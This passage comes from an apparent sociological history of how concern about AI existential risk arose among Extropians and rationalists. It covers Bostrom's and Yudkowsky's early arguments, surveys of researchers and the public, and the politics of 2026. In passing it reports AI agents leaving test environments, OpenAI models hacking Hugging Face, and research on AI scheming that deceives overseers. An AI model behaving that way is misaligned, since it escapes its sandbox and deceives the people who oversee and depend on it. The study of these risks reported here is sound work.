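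A larger source is the readership of Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten. The blog's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports that 5,981 people took part and about 5,500 agreed to share their answers publicly. In the 2022 survey, 13 percent of readers counted themselves members of the LessWrong community, 42 percent said they sort of did, and 44 percent did not. Since all of them read the same blog, comparing the AI views of members and non-members would show what membership adds to reading it, at least for the years since AI risk became widely known.

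To study the early years, researchers need the 256,000 messages from the Extropians' mailing list. They should begin with who replied to whom and leave the content for later. From the replies, they could calculate Gross and Rayner's transitivity for each month and the share of newcomers who got an answer. This would establish how closed the list was before they examined what its members feared, and so avoid the circularity that Boholm criticized.

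Then coders who could not see names or dates would mark whether each message treated AI as a danger to all humanity, whom it blamed, and what remedy it proposed. A language model could code the whole archive while people checked a few thousand messages by hand. A small random sample would not be enough, because if one message in fifty treated AI as dangerous, a sample of 2,000 would contain about forty of them, too few to compare years. The archive's existing topic tags would not help much either, because they depend on keywords, and most Extropians who mentioned AI were looking forward to it.

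Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If the sect explanation is right, replies should turn inward before alarm grows, and alarmed writers should blame companies and governments. If the worriers were individualists, alarm should appear among people who expected the most from machines, whatever their ties to other subscribers. If donors mattered most, alarm should rise after 2004, when Thiel became involved. If people simply noticed a real danger, alarm should follow particular essays and technical results, and should reach loosely attached readers about as fast as regulars.

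The list moved to a new platform after technical trouble, and its archives have a gap of about a year and a half. The gap appears to fall in 2002 and 2003, just when Yudkowsky recognized the danger in his own plans. Adrian Tymes, who wrote on both versions of the list, believes that most of the frequent posters moved across, so researchers could still compare the same people before and after the gap. The SL4 messages would cover some of the missing months.

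The study also needs communities that never took up AI risk, because the archives of people who worried cannot show why others did not. The organizations that Thiel presented to wealthy guests in 2010 are a ready-made set. The Seasteading Institute and the SENS Foundation, for example, shared the Singularity Institute's donor, its interest in bold technology and some of its libertarian friends, but neither made AI its cause. Thiel's money was therefore not enough to produce the worry. A proper comparison would score each organization for group and grid and then look for any catastrophe its members feared. Cultural theory predicts that members of the most closed and equal organizations feared one, even if it had nothing to do with machines. Cryonics societies, which drew on many of the same people as the Extropians, would be another good case.

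The group houses would need a different method, because nobody kept records of conversations there. They are the only setting in the table with a strong case for the sect reading, and no one has counted them. Most of the people who lived in them could still answer a questionnaire about who chose the housemates, who settled quarrels, what they believed about AI when they moved in, and which of their friends kept in touch after they moved out.

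## How the origin shaped the description of the danger

People who have never read the SL4 mailing list now argue about AI in terms its subscribers would recognize, such as existential risk, an intelligence explosion, paperclips and the odds of doom. Some of these terms carry assumptions that few people outside transhumanist circles would have shared in 2001, while others could have come from any careful engineer. Reading the original texts helps distinguish the two.

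### Extinction and the loss of a future

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term "existential risk" for dangers that threaten everyone and allow no recovery. The bad outcome must be one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." A stolen car harms one person, a recession harms a country, and a thinning ozone layer harms everybody, but people can recover from all three.

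The words about potential reflect Bostrom's background. He hoped that people would become posthuman, with far greater minds and much longer lives, and he put a permanent failure to get there, which he called a "crunch", in the same class as extinction. A world where technology stalled for good would be a crunch, even if people went on living in it. So would a world government that halted progress, and Bostrom imagined that a "fundamentalist religious or ecological movement" might come to dominate the world and stop progress. Ecological activists, who warn of the end of the world in Douglas and Wildavsky's book, appear on Bostrom's list as a possible cause of it.

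He thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction, so the wide definition affected his principles more than his priorities. But his priorities were unusual too, and an ecologist would have been very unlikely to share them. As a basis for discussion, he ranked eleven routes to sudden extinction roughly by probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and third the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, ahead of every kind of disease, and runaway global warming came last.

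Bostrom presented an early version of his paper in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he then invited the institute's readers to comment and wondered whether the paper might become one of the institute's white papers. He thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins, a founder of the Singularity Institute, among others. He cited Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky quoted his definition.

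### The price of delay

To someone with these values, any delay is expensive. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the expense by supposing that people will one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and use its stars to power computers that run human minds. He used rough figures:

- The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
- A computer drawing on one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
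- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer.
- The stars could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in colonizing space means losing about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ each second. Bostrom also calculated the loss for people with biological bodies, assuming ten billion per star, and it was still more than ten trillion lives a second.

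Bostrom argued that whether people ever settle the stars matters far more than when, even though numbers like these seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Simple algebra gives the same figure. Suppose settled galaxies would produce value V each year for T years, and the chance of settling them is p. The expected value is p × V × T. Raising p by 0.01 adds 0.01 × V × T, while waiting D years loses p × V × D. These are equal when D = 0.01 × T ÷ p. If T is a billion years, D is 10 million years when p is 1, and longer when p is smaller.

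An Extropian could accept all this without giving up any of More's principles about growth and technology, or deciding that nature is fragile or companies are wicked. The argument starts from the enthusiasts' own belief in an enormous future, and the more there is to lose, the more patience it justifies. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, endorsed the argument on a blog that he describes as the ramblings of a "somewhat libertarian stock market speculator". The paper came too late to explain Yudkowsky's change of mind, but it shows how people with similar hopes could follow him.

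The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom also considered the view that obligations are mainly to people who are alive now or will be born anyway. On that view, he calculated, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a harm he put in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. If some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, they also have a reason to want faster progress, since they would otherwise die of old age first. In their 2026 debate, More gave Yudkowsky nearly this answer, so they seem to disagree partly about whether possible future people count as much as living ones.

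According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the effective altruists' discussion site EA Forum, people who use the phrase in discussions of extinction now typically mean the loss from never settling the stars, rather than the loss from settling them late.

### A job for a few able programmers

In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians on 18 April that a long-promised paper was ready for comment from "the academic and futurist communities". KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from two weeks later, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity".

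In the finished version of June 2001, Yudkowsky was stricter. He defined Friendliness as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any system able to make real-world plans, however far it later advanced. This ruled out keeping the system ignorant or giving it false beliefs, because that would fail once it became clever enough. He also thought it safer to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. The system had to want to be Friendly, and only its programmers could bring that about. He expected this work to take less than a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI.

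Yudkowsky then graded the policies with plus and minus signs. Regulation got a minus because he thought legislators would choose rules that sounded plausible, such as unbreakable laws for robots, and no court could check whether a system's goals were sound. "Relinquishment", Joy's proposal that people give up the most dangerous technologies, also got a minus, since a ban would leave the work to countries and factions that ignored it. "Selective support", which meant speeding up the technology one prefers, got a plus. Yudkowsky trusted that the smartest researchers would have the most advanced projects, and he saw no reason to expect more from a committee of distinguished scientists.

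This is an individualist's program, in which competition finds the right people and government gets in the way. It also suited an institute with hardly any staff and no influence on governments, because it described a problem that a few people could solve. Yudkowsky had a technical argument for hurrying too. As computers improve, he reasoned, people need less skill to build an AI but just as much to make it Friendly, so waiting makes it more likely that someone will build one that isn't. Bostrom's case for accepting a delay of millions of years holds only if the delay lowers the risk, and Yudkowsky thought it would raise it.

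The institute still held much the same position nine years later. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce, so their main approach was to promote Friendly AI. By then they also recommended research on international cooperation, to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

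### Paperclips instead of villains

The phrase "intelligence explosion" came from Good, and Yudkowsky and colleagues credited him with it. The examples of what might follow came largely from the early carriers. In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed a story that skeptics might tell, in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and it turns the solar system into computing equipment, exterminating humanity in the process. A few months later Bostrom used almost the same example with an unnamed mathematical problem, and added that the machine would kill the person who asked the question.

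In 2003 the example changed from mathematics to paperclips. In an essay that year on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky had used paperclips on the Extropians' list in March 2003, and it is unclear who thought of them first. In Bostrom's version, the programmers make a mistake when they design the system's goals. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a system whose creators gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on something arbitrary, such as tiny molecules shaped like paperclips.

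Paperclips make a good illustration because nobody cares about them, so listeners have no reason to argue over whether the goal was noble or sinister. Yudkowsky and colleagues make the same point without paperclips in a section titled "Indifference, Not Malice". In this account, a machine may use the energy and materials people need to stay alive for something else, and the only people at fault are a few well-meaning engineers.

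An egalitarian telling the same story would ask who owned the factory. Bostrom raised this concern in 2002, when he described a world that reflects "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers" of the first superintelligence. In the 2003 essay he also warned that the builders of a superintelligence might make it serve only themselves. This political version of the danger was available from the start, but the paperclip version became famous.

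### Putting a number on doom

Bostrom gave his subjective opinion that it would be "misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame, so the figure is hard to test. He thought the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the chance were 1 percent.

Bostrom defended giving a number for something that had never happened by arguing that people have to act on their best current estimate, even when it later proves wrong. Before the first atomic test, for example, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but they did not know that, so Bostrom counted the test as a real risk at the time. To explain what he meant by an estimate, he pointed to Hanson's proposal for markets where people bet on disputed claims. He added that betting on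 human extinction would be foolish, since nobody could collect.

Yudkowsky used numbers to argue against people who refused to compare risks. He wrote that frightened people may reject a plan with a definite 20 percent risk of extinction in favor of one with a 5 percent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk. The total risk of extinction under the plan they prefer is about 86 percent (0.95 × 0.90).

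The habit of putting a probability on catastrophe was older than the mailing lists. John F. Kennedy is said to have once put the odds of nuclear war "somewhere between one out of three and even". The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 percent chance of dying out within five centuries, and in 2003 Martin Rees thought its odds of surviving the twenty-first century were no better than even. The small communities that first took up AI risk were unusual in asking everyone for a figure, in the Oxford conference survey of 2008 and in LessWrong's regular surveys. People now ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe. A percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. It also lets people disagree by degrees, which suits a community that admires betting markets better than it suits one whose members must agree on an image of evil.

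### What AI ethics researchers worry about

AI ethics, the study of the harm that AI systems do to people and societies, developed separately and focused on different dangers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety, some of them from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination. Others covered the mistreatment of crowdworkers, who do piecework such as labeling data for AI systems. The table gives examples of subjects that appeared only or mainly in one field.

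| | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Automated decisions that people cannot appeal, algorithms that manage workers, data collected without consent, unequal effects on the climate and environment | AI that improves itself, collusion among AI systems, tampering with the signals that reward a system |
| Remedies | Giving affected people a part in design, openness by institutions | Tracing how a model works inside, monitoring its written reasoning |

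The ethics column resembles what Douglas and Wildavsky expected of egalitarian critics. In it, powerful institutions cause the harm, people with little power suffer it, and the remedy is to give those people more say. But most of these harms are current, local and repairable, whereas the theory expects a sect to focus on a vast and irreversible one. The early adopters of AI risk described such a danger but blamed hardly anyone for it. Cultural theory predicts that one community will both blame powerful institutions and warn of a vast danger, but each of these communities did only one. Ethics researchers who publish at academic conferences are also not a closed group of equals, so they resemble a sect more in outlook than in organization.

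In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller report that critics on the ethics side object, much as Gebru and Torres do, that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, while critics on the safety side think calls for justice are too vague for engineers to build into a system.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how little researchers in the two fields work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked authors who had written papers together, keeping the 4,564 who had at least two papers in the set. Of these links, 83.1 percent joined people in the same category. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 percent of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent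 when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

In the study, the best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a few people hold the fields together, because the share was still 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general. There is a real gap between the fields, but half of the 4,564 authors had work that matched keywords from both.

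The study cannot show that the mailing lists caused the gap. Researchers also choose co-authors in their own departments, and Roytburg and Miller count security and robustness as safety, subjects that attract people with no interest in extinction. They left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the older safety community writes.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see four ways of dealing with the divide. People can try to discredit the other side, refuse to discuss the disagreement, share conferences while talking past one another, or work on common problems while being open about their differences. They favor the last and identify many common problems, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable tests and weak governance. They also found that the two fields' abstracts had become more alike, mainly because safety papers had moved toward ethics. They caution that some of the convergence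 may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write. One of them categorized all 3,550 papers alone, from titles and abstracts.

### After others took up the danger

Descriptions from 2001 presented a careless programmer as the person most likely to destroy the world with AI. Bostrom's paper also discussed terrorists and tyrants, but mostly as users of nanotechnology or engineered viruses. Once companies sold AI to millions of people, its users became part of the danger. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found safety researchers writing about AI that helps people design biological weapons, attack computer networks or stage a coup. Ethics researchers had also written about misuse, mostly since 2024, in papers on impersonation and on bypassing models' safeguards.

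People also began to see loss of control as a question about companies. Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments had tested a single gatekeeper, but the incidents of 2026 led people to ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic had set up their tests properly.

The proposed remedies changed the most, partly because people applied to AI a remedy that had been proposed for nanotechnology. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if a country refused to help regulate nanotechnology that could build self-copying robots, others might have to attack it before any disaster happened. But he argued that people should want superintelligence early, because it could advise them on policy and help them build defenses against nanotechnology. Yudkowsky later applied much of Bostrom's reasoning about nanotechnology to AI when he called for a treaty backed by air strikes on data centers. Other people have since asked governments for pauses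 and bans, which the institute had dismissed as unworkable in 2010.

### How much the problem dictated

Perhaps anyone who thought hard about superhuman machines would have described the danger in these terms. Wiener warned in 1960 that we must be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want, which is also the point of Bostrom's paperclip story, and Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. The early adopters seem to have known little of this work at first. If they reached the same ideas independently, it was probably because of the problem itself, and the kind of community they belonged to explains little about this part of the description.

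The origin explains more about how the stakes were described. Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong goals makes sense without counting lives around distant stars or ranking a permanent halt in technology alongside extinction. People who did not already hope for a posthuman future would have had little reason to treat such a halt as comparable to extinction.

The remedies people proposed also reflected their views of technology and government more than their views of the danger. Joy feared many of the same technologies as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but he wanted people to hold back, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted to hurry.

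Yudkowsky eventually asked for the kind of government action he had once rated as negative. His early libertarian outlook may have delayed this change.

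## How the origin shaped the response of outsiders

Outsiders rejected the early warnings about AI for two reasons. Many thought the danger was too remote or too vague to study, whoever described it. Others distrusted the people describing it, who came from transhumanist mailing lists and amateur blogs. The origin of the concern explains only the distrust, but critics often raised both objections together.

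### Too early to worry

Computer scientists who dismissed the warning in the 2010s mostly said that it came too soon. In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in *The Guardian* that AI would not turn into a Frankenstein's monster. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The same year the computer scientist Michael Littman said that designing protections against dangerous AI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected these and many similar remarks in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Both want people to take AI risk seriously, and they sort the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so their survey is more useful as a record of the objections than as an impartial assessment of them.

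These objections depended on the state of the technology, which has since advanced. Engineers in 2026 have real AI agents that leave their test environments, so the cars in Littman's analogy are now on the road.

Distrust of the people warning about AI risk lasts longer because advances in AI can't dispel it. The *Observer* called the Extropians a cult in 1995, and Farrell was still writing about cults in 2023. Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (September 2026) has chapter titles like "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Duncan argues that the rationalists' record, including salvation stories and abusive experiments, matters now that former members are asking the public to trust them about AI.

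### The cost of working outside universities

The distrust was strong among academics. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most of them considered the field "very fringe". In the same article, Naomi Saphra of Harvard, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their reaction to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". This criticism comes from a publication friendly to the field, since Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is also one of its best-known donors.

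AI safety researchers had practical reasons to stay out of universities. Peer review took months, few departments could afford the computing power, and people who expected superhuman machines within a few years were reluctant to spend time writing papers. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons they gave him for not publishing at the usual conferences. They said they were too busy, did not know how to write such papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last reason is what one would expect from members of a closed group.

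Many people working on AI risk published on LessWrong, where their work appeared beside posts on transhumanism. Krueger wrote that some established researchers thought the site's users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but feel very sure of themselves. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. It admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on the subject professionally is not enough.

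By staying out, safety researchers lost an easy way to show strangers that someone independent had checked their work. Transformer describes a paper on "scheming", the possibility that an AI system deceives its overseers to pursue hidden goals. The paper warns that people studying scheming could repeat the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes language half a century ago and saw what they hoped to see. It also notes that a small, tight-knit group wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

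Academic critics can also miss much of what the early carriers wrote. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They searched only two academic databases to find rigorous work, although they noted that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They found a good deal of speculation, including one paper whose author expects AI to develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The argument that Wiener, Bostrom and Yudkowsky made does not require a conscious machine. By leaving out blogs, the reviewers judged the idea partly by some of its weakest versions, but the people who published on blogs share the blame.

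### The survey that Dietterich would not answer

In January 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey by AI Impacts, whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Half of them gave a probability of at least 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

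Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, and he thought almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but he wanted funding for careful study, rather than guesses, about each risk and benefit.

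This objection concerns how the questions were written, so someone who had never heard of LessWrong could make it. Other critics brought up the origin directly. AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and Open Philanthropy, and some researchers suspected that the movement had influenced the wording. Grace replied that she could "probably denounce EA or something", but that she had also written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. She could improve the questions, and had already tried to reach more people than in earlier surveys, but she could not change who had funded AI Impacts.

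Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the AI Impacts survey and regretted it because the questions left out how an extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, mostly because she does not reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

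Refusals matter because only about 14 percent of the invited researchers took part. Half of the participants answered 5 percent or higher, but the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 7 percent, if all the others would have answered lower, to about 93 percent, if none would have. Neither extreme is likely, but researchers who dislike the "doomer" perspective probably decline more often than those who share it, which would make the profession look more worried than it is. The label may therefore have distorted some of the evidence on whether the worry is confined to a few circles.

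### The same warning from famous people

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the technology's dangers. Later that month, he and fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Neither had started out on the mailing lists. Readers who would have ignored a post on SL4 could now see much the same claim signed by scientists who had helped develop the technology.

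Politicians responded quickly. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues report that in October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the groups drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California the Center for AI Safety helped write SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

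The famous signatures probably helped, but they came six months after ChatGPT had given the public its own reason to think about powerful AI, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Something similar happened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on the 8th. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Hinton told the BBC program *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that, the week before, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had described AI as entering a frightening, uncontrollable phase.

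In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball wondered why a junior researcher's posts had made such an impact when the warning was not new. He noted that Bostrom had published much the same thing in 2014, and that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had done so the year before Coxon resigned. Ball was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where the claims came from, and thought they assumed that the people who build AI must know best.

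Hubinger had worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, but headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) identified him by his current employer. People who might once have dismissed his estimate as typical of MIRI now heard it as the opinion of a company insider.

Still, Coxon would probably have attracted less public attention in September if OpenAI's models had not hacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

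### What researchers and the public believe

Fear of looking foolish may affect ordinary people as well as professors. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organization that effective altruists often draw on, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI. In 2023, when the polling company YouGov gave the British public a list to choose from, 17 percent picked AI. By contrast, 58 percent named climate change unprompted and 38 percent picked it from the list. To explain AI's unusual result, Rethink Priorities speculates that people may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, or may think of it but keep quiet because it sounds silly.

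American polls show how much more common the worry has become, although the questions differ too much to allow a single trend line.

| Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Half said 5% or more |
| 2023 | American liberals | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% |
| 2023 | American conservatives | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% |
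| 2026 | American liberals | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% |
| 2026 | American conservatives | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 44% |
| September 2026 | American adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The party comparison comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, and the last figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The divergence since 2023 is surprising because the Extropians, among whom the concern originated, were mostly libertarians, yet liberals account for nearly all of the recent increase in worry.

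The public does not seem to have simply taken its worries about AI from experts. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, compared 400 registered American voters with 120 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Voters thought existential risks from AI were more likely than the researchers did, and more of them wanted development to slow down. Both groups considered such risks less likely than economic or ethical harm, but more damaging if they occurred. The gap between the groups is uncertain because the 120 researchers were a very small part of the 8,000 invited.

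### Nobody seems to have tested the messenger

The best test would be an experiment in which people read the same warning with different names on it. There seems to be no published experiment like this, nor one in which researchers tell only some participants about the idea's transhumanist past and compare the two groups' reactions.

The most closely related study took place at Harvard in March 2026. Organizers surveyed people before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and matched the before and after answers of 89 of them. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent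 of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

A book by the best-known early advocate evidently did not put these newcomers off. But they had chosen to come, their estimates were already far above the public's, and there was no comparison group. The results don't show whether Hinton would have persuaded more of them, or whether the increase lasted.

A proper experiment would be cheap. Researchers could give the same short passage on the danger to four random groups of American adults and attribute it to Hinton, an AI company's chief executive, a LessWrong user, or nobody. If 73 percent of one group were concerned afterward, as in the Quinnipiac poll, each group would need about 340 people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual significance level. A five-point difference would require about 1,300 per group. A fifth group could first read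 an accurate paragraph about the Extropians. If that paragraph made little difference, the origin would mainly interest historians and critics like Duncan and Torres.

### How the center took over an earlier danger

Officials and companies that agree with a border group that a danger exists seldom accept its remedy. Environmentalists in the 1970s wanted industry to remove the risks they had identified. Defenders of industry answered that the world is full of risks and that somebody ought to study them all calmly. Hacking explained in The New York Review of Books how this answer created work for a new kind of expert, the professional risk assessor. By 1982 these experts had a journal and a society.

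Hacking reviewed one of their books, *Acceptable Risk*, together with *Risk and Culture*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had funded the research for *Acceptable Risk* through the nuclear division of Union Carbide, a chemical company. Hacking accepted that the book was independent, but noticed that it called for quicker decisions and counted the cost of each day's delay in restarting a nuclear plant. The protesters had asked whether the plants should run at all. He worried that experts would stop looking for the right decision and settle for a quick one that pleased everybody for a while.

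At least four decades ago, Chauncey Starr and his colleague Chris Whipple, whose institute depended on the electric utilities, called environmentalists part of the "conflict industry". David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI, now belittles critics in a similar way when he describes a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

But Hacking did not think all risk analysis was a trick. He wrote that an outside engineer who works out everything that could go wrong in a plant often finds blunders in its design, even when the final numbers mean little.

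AI companies have begun to give such outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced arrangements with METR and three other organizations, under which it can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. Assessors working under these terms may well find Hacking's blunders, but their work concerns particular models and safeguards, not whether companies should try to build a superintelligence.

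The assessors' background makes AI different from nuclear power. Starr and Whipple came from the nuclear industry's side, whereas METR began as a project of a nonprofit whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked on safety at OpenAI. Transformer reports that METR has hired people from AI companies and from organizations linked to effective altruism. The center has therefore recruited many of its inspectors from the communities that raised the alarm. This should make the inspectors harder to fool about the danger. But they may also be former colleagues, friends or partners of the people they inspect, so outsiders who distrust these circles have little reason to trust their inspections.

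Cultural theory predicts a split between professionals with limited tasks and activists who ask for more. The record fits this prediction, since MIRI's demands have grown while evaluators run specific tests. But the models also improved over the same years, and that may be enough to explain the pattern.

The European Union relies less on the companies' consent. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself and limit their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. Von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had used the language of the small communities that first took up AI risk in her speech three years earlier, but officials can use these powers without sharing Bostrom's hopes for a posthuman future.

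### The hoax and the ban

On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon's resignation, Trump dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity as a "HOAX". *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he blamed a conspiracy against AI and data centers, and said that only China was happy about it. He grouped the warnings with those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) adds that he grouped them with the investigation into Russian interference in American elections. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election season.

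Trump was answering Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, who had just published an essay calling for slower AI development. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He said little about Extropians, rationalists or the Singularity.

Critics on the left saw the warnings as advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who talk of extinction are promoting their work as supremely important and worth enormous investment. That may explain some executives' language, but it fits poorly with Amodei's request for a slowdown and with the fall in stocks on the morning of Trump's posts, when investors feared slower construction of data centers.

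Trump and Seymour both attribute the warning to the interests of the people giving it. Critics used to dismiss the worriers as cranks with nothing to lose, but now accuse them of being rich and standing to gain. By September 2026 the center was divided rather than complacent, with several heads of AI companies asking for oversight and the president refusing it.

The refusal was short-lived. On 4 October Trump announced a federal AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

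In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, which has not become law. Of all the political responses, theirs comes closest to what Douglas and Wildavsky expected of the border. Sanders has spent his career attacking large corporations, and the bill treats a vast danger as a reason to restrain them. The Singularity Institute had rated regulation negatively in 2001, so concern about AI risk took a quarter of a century to reach the kind of politics that the theory associates with it.

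Most Americans want something between Trump's first position and the bill. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

### Does the old label still matter?

The label still matters to some people who study the subject closely. In November 2026 Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hoped that young progressives newly elected to Congress would listen to it. The institute would oppose the ideologies behind the effort to build what Torres calls a "Digital God". The label once counted against people who feared AI, and it is now also used against the companies building it. A progressive in Congress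 could therefore accept everything Torres says about the origin and still vote for a ban.

The wider public seems to care much less about who is giving the warning. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, some of whom are among the most prominent people warning of that danger. At least 47 percent must therefore have held both views.
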